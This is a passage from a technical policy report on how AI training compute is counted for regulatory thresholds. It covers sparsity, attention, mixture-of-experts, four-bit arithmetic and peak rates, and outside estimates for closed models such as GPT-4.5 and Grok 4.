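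Nvidia's data sheets present this saving as a doubled peak rate, labelled "with sparsity". For the H100 they list 1,979 TFLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 3,958 in FP8, both twice the chip's peak rate for ordinary matrices. Anyone who misses the label doubles their compute estimate. If the outsider who assumed 40% utilization for DeepSeek-V3 had also used the FP8 rate with sparsity, the estimate would have been 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4.6 times the simple architecture count and above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

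| How someone might count DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | FLOP | Relative to 3.29 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 |
| Active parameters, plus attention to earlier tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| Active parameters, plus every attention comparison | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 |
| 40% of the FP8 peak | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
| 40% of the FP8 peak "with sparsity" | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 |
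| Total parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 18 |

The doubled rate is a strange choice for the hardware formula even when a run uses the 2:4 pattern, because half of the operations it counts never happen. Erben and colleagues say the architecture count should include only operations on non-zero parameters, and the hardware count should use the corresponding peak rate. If they mean the doubled rate, their two methods give counts that differ by a factor of two for the same run. Using the ordinary peak rate would count only the non-zero operations.

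*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that operations on zeros should count toward training compute. It notes that training often involves multiplying or adding zeros because of sparsity or dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. The hardware performs these operations even though the final model didn't strictly need them, and developers often use such techniques because they improve performance. The paper's main reason for counting them is that developers could exploit any exemption.

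Both rules give 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, because no chip carries out the work of an expert that the router didn't pick. Both also exclude the zeros that a chip skips under the 2:4 pattern. They differ only when the zeros are scattered and the chip multiplies them anyway. If half the parameters are zero in that case, Casper and colleagues' rule gives twice the other rule's count.

When the hardware still performs the multiplications by zero, counting them seems the better rule for a cap, because an inspector can check how long the chips ran much more easily than which parameters were zero at each step of a months-long run. Erben and colleagues have a point that multiplying by zero is unlikely to make a model more capable, but a developer who wants those operations left out of the count can use a pattern of zeros that the hardware skips.

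### Attention that skips tokens

The attention computation that the simple formula leaves out matters most on long passages. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained the model for 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000. These steps covered about 126 billion tokens, equal to 0.9% of the pre-training tokens, but took 119,000 chip hours, equal to 4.5% of the pre-training hours. The simple formula gives 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP for this phase. Scaling up the attention share in Zhao and colleagues' figures gives about 1.05 × 10^23, nearly four times as much.

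This hardly affects the total for DeepSeek-V3, because the phase was short. Erben and colleagues advise a more detailed formula for training runs that mainly use passages longer than 100,000 tokens, but in a model like DeepSeek-V3, attention already more than doubles the count at 32,000 tokens.

The correction is harder for newer models because many no longer compare each token with all earlier ones. In Beam, five out of six layers compare each token with only the previous 512. Reflection trained Beam on passages of 16,384 tokens. At that length, the fuller formula used for Llama would add 37% to the count, while the company reports an addition of about 2%. The simple formula is therefore nearly right for a model like this, and the standard correction makes the count less accurate.

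*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on DeepSeek-V3's successor, describes another method, which merges the stored information from several neighbouring tokens into one entry. In some layers, each new token attends to only a selection of these entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry, and each new token attends to all the entries. With a million tokens of context, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2, despite having more active parameters. That figure is for using the model, but the method should reduce operations in the forward pass of training in a similar way.

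Linear attention designs, such as Mamba-2 and Lightning Attention, keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing tokens, so the compute per token stays the same however long the passage is. If a regulator applied the correction for ordinary attention to these designs, the error would grow with passage length. To count training compute properly for any of these models, a regulator needs to know the type of attention in each layer as well as the length of the passages.

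Utilisation figures have the same problem. Beam's utilisation fell to 7.7% in a later phase with passages of about 512,000 tokens, but Reflection leaves attention out of the operations it counts. If each passage had been a single document, attention would have more than doubled the operations, and the true utilisation would have been more than twice as high. An estimate of that phase's compute from its chip hours and the 7.7% figure would also leave out attention.

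### How far total and active parameters have moved apart

DeepSeek-V2 had 11 times as many total parameters as active ones, and DeepSeek-V3 had 18 times as many. The ratio is 33 for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, and 21 for Beam.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if we count only active parameters and 3.2 × 10^26 if we count all of them. The first figure is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and the second is three times California's threshold of 10^26. The active-parameter figure is the right one to start from, but it is so close to the EU's threshold that almost any of the smaller corrections, such as counting attention or an extra prediction module, could put the run over it.

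The changing ratio also limits what outsiders can infer from a model's size. If DeepSeek had published only V4-Pro's total and an analyst had assumed V3's ratio, the estimate would have been 88 billion active parameters, 1.8 times the actual number. A model may also have more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists its model's active parameters as "8B/16B", so an analyst who had to pick one without knowing how many training tokens used each could be off by a factor of two.

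It is also unclear how to count compute when developers combine models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The sum is 10^26, but for practical reasons they recommend counting only the largest, while conceding that developers could hide compute this way. Their recommendation is for a reporting threshold. Under a cap, the same rule would let a developer train ten models just below the limit and combine them into one with nearly ten times the permitted compute. The combined model may not get the full benefit of that compute. Tao and colleagues train their mixture-of-experts model from scratch because, in an earlier study, the head start from reusing a trained dense model didn't last. Still, counting the sum would make a cap safer, since no reasonable margin could cover a nearly tenfold undercount.

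## Training in four-bit arithmetic: when one operation is no longer like another

DeepSeek-V3's eight-bit arithmetic made it easy to pick the wrong peak rate. Nvidia has since trained large models mostly with four-bit numbers, which its newest chips multiply almost nine times as fast as 16-bit ones. The same chips can therefore perform very different numbers of operations in the same time, depending on the format. Four-bit numbers are also so coarse that drafters have to decide whether an operation on them should count in full. Better records can correct a wrong peak rate, but they can't settle this question, which is a matter of definition.

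### From 32 bits to four

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent bits determine its range, and the mantissa bits determine its precision. FP32 has eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, enough for about seven decimal digits. BF16 has the same range but only seven mantissa bits, enough for between two and three digits. The more precise version of FP8 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. FP4 has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

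Few of the numbers in a model are close to these values, so groups of them share a scaling factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's format, in which sixteen neighbouring numbers share a factor chosen so that dividing by it turns the largest into roughly 6. If the largest is 0.30, the factor is 0.05. A neighbour of 0.12 then becomes 2.4, which the chip rounds to 2, so it now stands for 0.10. A neighbour of 0.01 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One unusually large number can therefore make its small neighbours round to zero, so for part of the calculation Nvidia first mixes the numbers together to spread the large ones out.

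The scaling factor is an eight-bit number, and a second factor in FP32 covers the whole matrix. MXFP4, an open industry format, shares each factor among 32 numbers, and the factor must be a power of two. In the worst case, the largest number in a group is scaled to 3 instead of 6, so the values 4 and 6 go unused.

Rounding to the nearest value causes a further problem in the backward pass. Many of the gradients, which are used to correct the parameters, are so small that they would round to zero every time. Nvidia therefore rounds gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the errors average out. Random errors harm training much less than a consistent bias would. The system also keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32, where small corrections can accumulate, and the chip adds up the products of four-bit numbers in FP32.

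A "four-bit" training run is a mixture of formats, because some layers still need more bits. When Nvidia used FP4 for every linear layer (the layers that multiply their inputs by parameters), the last few layers caused training to diverge, meaning that the prediction error rose out of control. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem even with better rounding. A model with 8 billion parameters diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its layers were in FP4, but trained normally when the last 15% of the network was in BF16.

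### Nvidia's four-bit runs

Nvidia's main test was a model with 12 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16, and left attention's comparisons and the output layer in higher precision. It also trained the same model in FP8. The four-bit run's loss, which measures prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher.

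The benchmark results differed less. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The four-bit model was slightly better at mathematics but worse at coding, where it scored 56.67 against the FP8 model's 59.52. Nvidia suspects noise in the coding tests, which is plausible because when Agrusa and colleagues repeated a four-bit run three times, the scores on similar coding tests varied by about 6%, more than the 5% difference here.

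Nvidia has since used the format for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports pre-training in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens with 12 billion active parameters, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 20 trillion tokens with 55 billion active parameters, or 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times a proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Four-bit run | Count (FLOP) | Compared with | Extra loss |
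|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | A full FP8 run | Slightly above 1.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens, improved method | 4.8 × 10^22 | A full BF16 run | Under 1.2% |
| 3.2 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens, improved method | 1.9 × 10^22 | A full BF16 run | Under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6 × 10^24 | Short BF16 branches | Under 0.4% on average |

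The figure for Ultra rests on the weakest comparison, though it looks the best. Instead of training a second Ultra in BF16, Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. Such a branch recovers much, but perhaps not all, of what the model lost by training in four bits. The last branch ended with a gap of only 0.03%, but training was becoming unstable at that point in both BF16 and FP4, so the gap is little evidence about the format. Nvidia also sells the chips that make four-bit training attractive. Still, it has shown that a developer can train a competitive model far above 10^24 FLOP with most of the arithmetic in four bits.

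### Using the wrong peak rate

The hardware formula uses the peak rate for the number format the chips ran in. Nvidia lists rates for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, so the rates for one chip are those figures divided by 40,000. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin's four-bit training rate is 3.5 times that of the GB200, from the earlier Blackwell generation. That implies a GB200 rate of 10 PFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second). The other Blackwell rates follow from the ratios Nvidia publishes. The rates below are per chip, in PFLOP/s, without the doubling for sparsity.

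| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | FP4 relative to 16-bit | Blended peak relative to 16-bit, with 90% in FP4 | Overcount from using the FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 0.99 | 1.98 | None | – | – | – |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.75 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

Erben and colleagues write that halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. This was true of Hopper and the GB200, but the GB300 triples its rate between FP8 and FP4, and Rubin more than quadruples it between 16 bits and FP8. Doubling Rubin's 16-bit rate twice to estimate its FP4 rate gives 16 PFLOP/s, less than half the real figure. Rubin's four-bit rate for inference (running a finished model) is higher, at 50 PFLOP/s, and using it for a training run would add 43% to the count.

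The blended peak is the rate of a chip that runs at full speed but uses a mixture of formats. Suppose 90% of the operations run in FP4 on a GB200, at four times the 16-bit rate, and the rest in BF16. The BF16 part takes 0.1 units of time and the FP4 part takes 0.9 / 4 = 0.225, so the whole takes 0.325, where doing everything in BF16 would take 1. The blended peak is therefore 1 / 0.325 = 3.1 times the 16-bit rate. An analyst who uses the FP4 peak for the whole run overcounts by 4 / 3.1 = 1.3. In general,

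overcount = 1 + s × (r − 1)

where s is the share of operations in 16 bits and r is the ratio of the FP4 rate to the 16-bit rate. A small share of slow operations matters more as the fast ones get faster. If the 12-billion-parameter model's 16% of linear layers also account for 16% of its operations, the overcount would be 1.5 on a GB200 and 2.2 on a Rubin.

Developers may also change formats during a run. Nvidia found that it could close the loss gap by switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training. With this switch, 31% of all operations would be in BF16, and counting at the FP4 peak would overcount by a factor of 1.9 on a GB200 and 3.4 on a Rubin. Switching only the forward pass gave most of the benefit, cutting the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, and affected about 6% of the operations. A regulator who wants a good hardware count therefore needs to know the format used in each layer, for each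 pass and phase of the run.

Assuming 16-bit arithmetic for a four-bit run causes an undercount instead. Suppose an inspector finds that 1,000 GB300 chips trained a model for ten days. Assuming BF16 and 40% utilisation, the inspector counts 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just below a cap of 10^24. If the developer ran 90% of the operations in FP4 and reached 40% of the peak for that mix of formats, the true figure is 3.5 × 10^24. The undercount is a factor of 4.0, or 0.60 orders of magnitude, and on a Rubin it would be 4.9, or 0.69. No error in counting Llama was that large. Erben and colleagues' rule for mixed formats would prevent the undercount, but it causes overcounts, shown in the table, that have grown with each of these chips.

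Utilisation adds a further error, as it did for DeepSeek-V3. Suppose a BF16 run on GB200s reaches 40% utilisation and the chips are idle 60% of the time. Moving 90% of the operations to FP4 makes the arithmetic 3.1 times as fast. If the idle time stays the same, the run takes 73% as long as before and the chips reach only 14% of their FP4 peak. An outsider who assumes the usual 40% would overcount by a factor of 2.9. This is close to a worst case, since four-bit numbers take up less memory, which reduces some of the idle time.

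None of these errors affects the architecture count, so it is the better method for a four-bit run if the regulator can get the inputs. The hardware count can then serve as a rough check.

### What a four-bit operation is worth

Erben and colleagues argue that the number format matters only for choosing the peak rate, because at equal FLOP a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16. They cite no measurements for this, and their comparison stops at 16 bits, although four-bit training is a much harder test of the claim.

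Researchers have tried to put a number on the effect with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that low precision acts like a reduction in the number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits and γ a constant fitted to experiments. When P is large, the bracket is close to 1 and N_eff is close to N. If N_eff is 90% of N, the run does about as well as a full-precision run with 90% of the operations. On this view, a developer can make up for low precision with a larger model, and Kumar and colleagues suggested that training larger models in lower precision may be the best use of a compute budget.

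Later work has changed the details. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that actual losses differed significantly from this law's predictions at low precision, and that training a low-precision model on more than a certain amount of data makes it worse. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and found the best trade-off at around four bits.

In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that adding parameters or data can't fully make up for the damage from low-precision training. They trained models of up to 0.91 billion parameters in 375 combinations of size, data and format. With FP8, the forward pass behaved as if the model had 98% to 99% of its parameters, and the lasting error was tiny. With NVFP4, it behaved as if the model had 92% of them, and the lasting error added about 0.02 to losses of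 a little over 3.

They explain the permanent part with a single-weight model. The weight's best value is 0.25, but the chip rounds it to a whole number before using it. While the rounded weight is 0, training pushes the unrounded master copy up. Once the copy rounds to 1, training pushes it back down. The rounded weight repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever, so the average loss stays above what a constant 0 would give.

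If part of the error is permanent, four-bit operations lose value as runs get larger, because that part doesn't shrink with the rest of the avoidable loss. Kim and colleagues calculate that if FP4 is three times as fast as BF16, developers should move the forward pass to FP8 at around 10^20 FLOP and the backward pass at around 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia trained Ultra in NVFP4 using more than 100 times as much compute as the higher of these thresholds.

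That doesn't refute the law, because Nvidia's chips offer a larger speed-up and Ultra kept many layers in higher precision. But the law is a poor guide at this scale. The largest run behind it took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and it fits badly with a direct measurement by Nvidia. On a model with 8 billion parameters, NVFP4 led to about 1.5% more loss than BF16, and MXFP4 to about 2.5%. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close that gap of roughly one percentage point. With the constants fitted by Kim and colleagues, the same improvement would take more than ten times as much data. The two groups used different text, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

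Nvidia's measurement also gives a rough value for a four-bit operation. If closing one percentage point of the loss gap takes 36% more tokens, closing the 1.5% gap takes 1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.6 times as many. An NVFP4 run is then equivalent to a BF16 run with about 63% as many operations. For Ultra's gap of 0.4%, the same conversion gives 88%, which is probably too high because reducing loss by each further percentage point takes more computation in a longer run.

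In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD measured the value of a four-bit operation directly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B design from scratch until it reached a fixed loss. This took 15,360 steps in BF16, 20% more with ordinary four-bit training, and 5% more with their best four-bit method, which would make a four-bit operation worth 83% or 95% of one in BF16. But they checked the loss only every 768 steps, or 5% of the BF16 run, so the true difference for the best method could be anything from zero to about 10%. The runs were also very short, at about 2 billion tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of four-bit methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that methods with similar results early on could differ more later.

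A four-bit run is therefore probably worth 60% to 95% of a BF16 run with the same number of operations, a difference of at most 0.2 orders of magnitude. Erben and colleagues' claim holds up fairly well even at four bits, provided the developer uses a good method and keeps the sensitive layers in higher precision. A developer with a bad method gets a weaker model than expected from the operation count, which does not undermine the purpose of a cap.

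### Equal counting, bits or measured effect

A rule can count every operation equally, weight each one by its number of bits, or weight it by its measured effect on the model. The European Commission's guidelines count all formats equally. The table shows Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run under all three conventions, again with 16% of the operations in BF16 and the rest in FP4. The measured-effect rows apply values from the other models to the run as a whole.

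| Convention | Count (FLOP) | Relative to equal counting | Difference in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1 | 0 |
| Measured effect, 5% more steps (AMD's best method) | 6.9 × 10^23 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Measured effect, 20% more steps (AMD's ordinary method) | 6.0 × 10^23 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| Measured effect, 1.5% more loss (Nvidia) | 4.5 × 10^23 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
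| By bits, with 16 bits counting in full | 2.7 × 10^23 | 0.37 | −0.43 |
| By bits, with 32 bits counting in full | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.19 | −0.73 |

On some chips, weighting operations by bit length would let an inspector calculate a count from chip time without knowing the number format, so the inspector could not choose the wrong peak rate. On an H100, halving the bits doubles the rate, so bits times operations per second is the same in BF16 and FP8. On a GB200, it is also the same in FP4. US export rules already use this product to rate chips. On newer chips, the inspector would still need to know the format, because the weighted rate in FP4 is 1.5 times that in BF16 on a GB300 and 2.2 times on a Rubin.

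The weights are also hard to define. The chip multiplies four-bit numbers but adds the products in FP32. If the additions count as 32-bit operations, an FP4 multiplication and addition average 18 bits, against 24 for BF16, and the discount shrinks from three quarters to one quarter. In AMD's experiment, the chips could not multiply in FP4, so Wang and colleagues rounded the numbers to four bits and then multiplied them in 16-bit arithmetic or higher. A developer could cite the rounding to claim the four-bit discount for these higher-precision operations.

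The larger problem is that the discount far exceeds the loss in quality. Under a cap weighted by bits, with 16 bits counting in full, a developer using Nvidia's mixture could perform 2.7 times as many operations as one using BF16. Since each of those operations is worth 60% to 95% as much as a BF16 operation, the resulting model would be about as good as one trained in BF16 with 1.6 to 2.6 times the permitted compute.

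Erben and colleagues come close to such a discount for BitNet, a design with one-bit weights. They recommend counting the operations actually performed, but then divide the usual six operations per parameter and token by BitNet's energy saving, which gives 0.16. An energy saving doesn't measure how many fewer operations were performed, and a 38-fold discount would be a large loophole if one-bit training ever worked well. *QuEST* has already reported stable training with one-bit weights and activations.

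Weighting by measured effect would be the fairest convention if anyone could measure the effect reliably. The right weight depends on which operations use four bits. In tests on a model with 430 million parameters, Kim and colleagues found that using FP4 only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94% to 1.22%, while using it only in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.32% to 0.72%, even though the backward pass has twice as many operations. The right weight also depends on the training method, and methods keep improving. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the loss gap from 0.94% with Nvidia's original method to 0.59%. A regulator would have to revise the weights regularly and would depend on chip makers and developers for most of the evidence.

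Counting four-bit and 16-bit operations equally avoids these problems, and it errs on the safe side by overstating the power of a four-bit run by a factor of 1.05 to 1.6. It also gives developers close to the cap a reason to go back to 16 bits, because the run takes longer and costs more but produces a better model for the same number of operations. If drafters estimate the dangerous level of compute from models trained in four bits, they should therefore expect a 16-bit run with the same count to be up to 1.6 times as effective, and allow up to 0.2 orders of magnitude for this in the margin.

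## Closed frontier models: estimating training compute from public information

Meta, DeepSeek and Nvidia published the parameter and token counts for the runs described so far, so anyone can estimate the compute of those runs with the architecture formula. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) publish neither figure for their leading models. Outsiders have to estimate the compute of these closed models from satellite images of data centres, remarks by executives, prices and test scores.

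Policy research draws on Epoch AI's database of such estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), for example, used it to forecast that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. The database has large gaps. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts 70 notable new base models for 2023, but only 44 of them have a training compute figure.

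### Confidence grades and stated ranges

Epoch AI has graded each compute estimate by the width of its 90% interval since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. These factors correspond to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude.

An estimate can count as "confident" even if the analyst had to assume the utilisation. A missing number format can lower it to "likely". MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model on one chip for a week but didn't report the format, which could change the count by a factor of four. If the chips and the training time are also guesses, the estimate is usually "speculative", as in Epoch AI's example of GPT-4.

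The grades in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP are high-precision, low-precision and speculative. The table relies on the assumption that these match the documentation's three grades in order, but GPT-4 is low-precision in the list, one grade better than in the documentation.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade in the list | Range implied by the grade | Epoch AI's range for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
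| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 3.8 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 (80% interval) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 6.4 × 10^24 to 6.4 × 10^26 | Only for chips and duration |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | 3.4 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
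| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | None |

The ranges for individual models are much narrower than their grades imply. One reason is that a grade describes the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and data), so it can reflect uncertainty about a model's size even when Epoch AI knows its compute fairly well. But some of the narrow ranges rest on little evidence. Epoch AI bases its range for Claude Opus 4 on guesses that an earlier and smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 is larger still.

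The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from its cost, which Anthropic's comments put at a few tens of millions of dollars. Dividing the cost by the rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, and the hardware formula does the rest:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × H × U

Suppose the phrase means $30 million to $60 million. H100s rented for $1.50 to $3 an hour, and large runs typically reach 30% to 50% utilisation. The lowest budget, highest rental price and lowest utilisation give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the opposite extremes give 7.1 × 10^25. A remark that sounds fairly specific therefore leaves a range of more than a factor of six.

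### GPT-4.5: four uncertain inputs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. To estimate its training compute, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips used and the length of the run. It believes that OpenAI used Microsoft's cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, and that the run probably lasted from May to September. It estimated the cluster's size from satellite imagery and another analyst's estimate. Its 10th to 90th percentile range is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for the number of chips and 90 to 165 days for the length of the run.

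The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. With 39% utilisation, the middle of the usual range for large runs, and the 16-bit peak rate, the count is

C = 63,000 × (122 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.39 = 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The number format is a fourth uncertainty. When a developer doesn't state it, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic on any chip that is faster at it, but using FP8 would double the chip's peak rate.

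| Input | Low | High | Factor either way from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 1.58 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.35 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.29 |
| Peak rate (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 1,979 | 1.41 |
| All four multiplied | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.9 |

Each of the four inputs has a range that extends at most a factor of 1.6 from its middle value. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the count could be off by a factor of 3.9, or 0.59 orders of magnitude, but this will rarely happen. If the errors are independent and each range covers 80% of the possibilities, the 80% range for the result is about a factor of two either way, and the 90% range is about a factor of 2.5. The true uncertainty may be a little smaller, because developers who switch to FP8 tend to reach a lower share of the peak, as DeepSeek did, which partly offsets FP8's higher peak.

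Epoch AI's list nevertheless puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the hardware count, apparently based on benchmark scores. Even with the smallest cluster and shortest run in Epoch AI's ranges, utilisation would have had to be only 21% to give so low a total. Epoch AI says it has more evidence about the cluster and duration than about the number of operations, so the hardware count is probably more accurate, unless OpenAI used part of the cluster for other work. The difference matters legally because California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP falls between the two estimates, well below the higher one.

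### Grok 4: an estimate built on an earlier estimate

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, by starting from its figures for Grok 3 and assuming how much xAI had scaled up. The Grok 3 estimate is also uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk said that Grok 3's pre-training took ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Grok 3 at 3.0 × 10^26, but it lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, about 50% more. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, training would take 88 days at the lower figure and 135 days at the higher one.

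Musk's "ten times" may be a round number, and official figures for the hardware aren't exact either. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives two sizes for the expanded cluster, 200,000 chips and 180,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It gives a 90% interval for the rental price, $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, but none for the number of hours. It calls the hours significantly uncertain because xAI's statements are often vague. The price range therefore adds about 7% uncertainty to the cost estimate, but the error in the hours could be much larger.

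Epoch AI's overview of its findings puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 246 million GPU-hours. At 30% to 50% utilisation, those hours yield between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic would take 57% utilisation, slightly more than NVIDIA reached in short benchmark runs of Llama, though xAI could have reached that total by using FP8 for part of the work.

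In September 2026, the same overview still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. According to the overview, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Growth may have slowed, but a larger run would also be missing from the list if nobody could estimate its compute, so the record is weak evidence about the newest models.

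Knowing how many chips a company has would only partly help in estimating a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but a developer uses much of its capacity for experiments and for serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public. The final runs of released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Applying one company's share to another could therefore give a total that is wrong by more than a factor of two, and that total would still have to be divided among several models. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, Denain and Wu's 90% interval for the training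 cost runs from $5 million to $51 million, a factor of 3.2 either side of the geometric midpoint.

### What price and speed reveal

A model's price and speed give clues to its size. Chips have to read the parameters from memory to produce each token, so a smaller model can run faster and more cheaply. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) compared GPT-4o with its predecessors. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

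Erdil then modelled the speed and cost of serving GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on H200 chips, assuming GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a model about an eighth of that size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin.

Estimating training compute from a model's size also requires guessing how many of its parameters are active and how many tokens it was trained on. If all 200 billion parameters are active, Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o implies 32 trillion training tokens. If only a quarter are active, it implies 127 trillion, more than three times the highest token count in the EU's guidelines. Price and speed can rule out some combinations of active parameters and tokens, but they can't identify the correct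 one.

Price has also become a weaker clue to model size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. Only some of that decline comes from smaller models, so an analyst can't infer a change in size from prices a year apart without separating the causes.

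### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When the hardware and the architecture are both secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across the benchmarks available for that model.

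The curve is least informative near the top. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 50% to 88%. Going from 50% to 52% then takes about 10% more compute, but going from 95% to 97% takes about 85% more. A few leaked test questions in the training data can therefore make a strong model appear to have used almost twice as much compute as it did.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest.

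| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate relative to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
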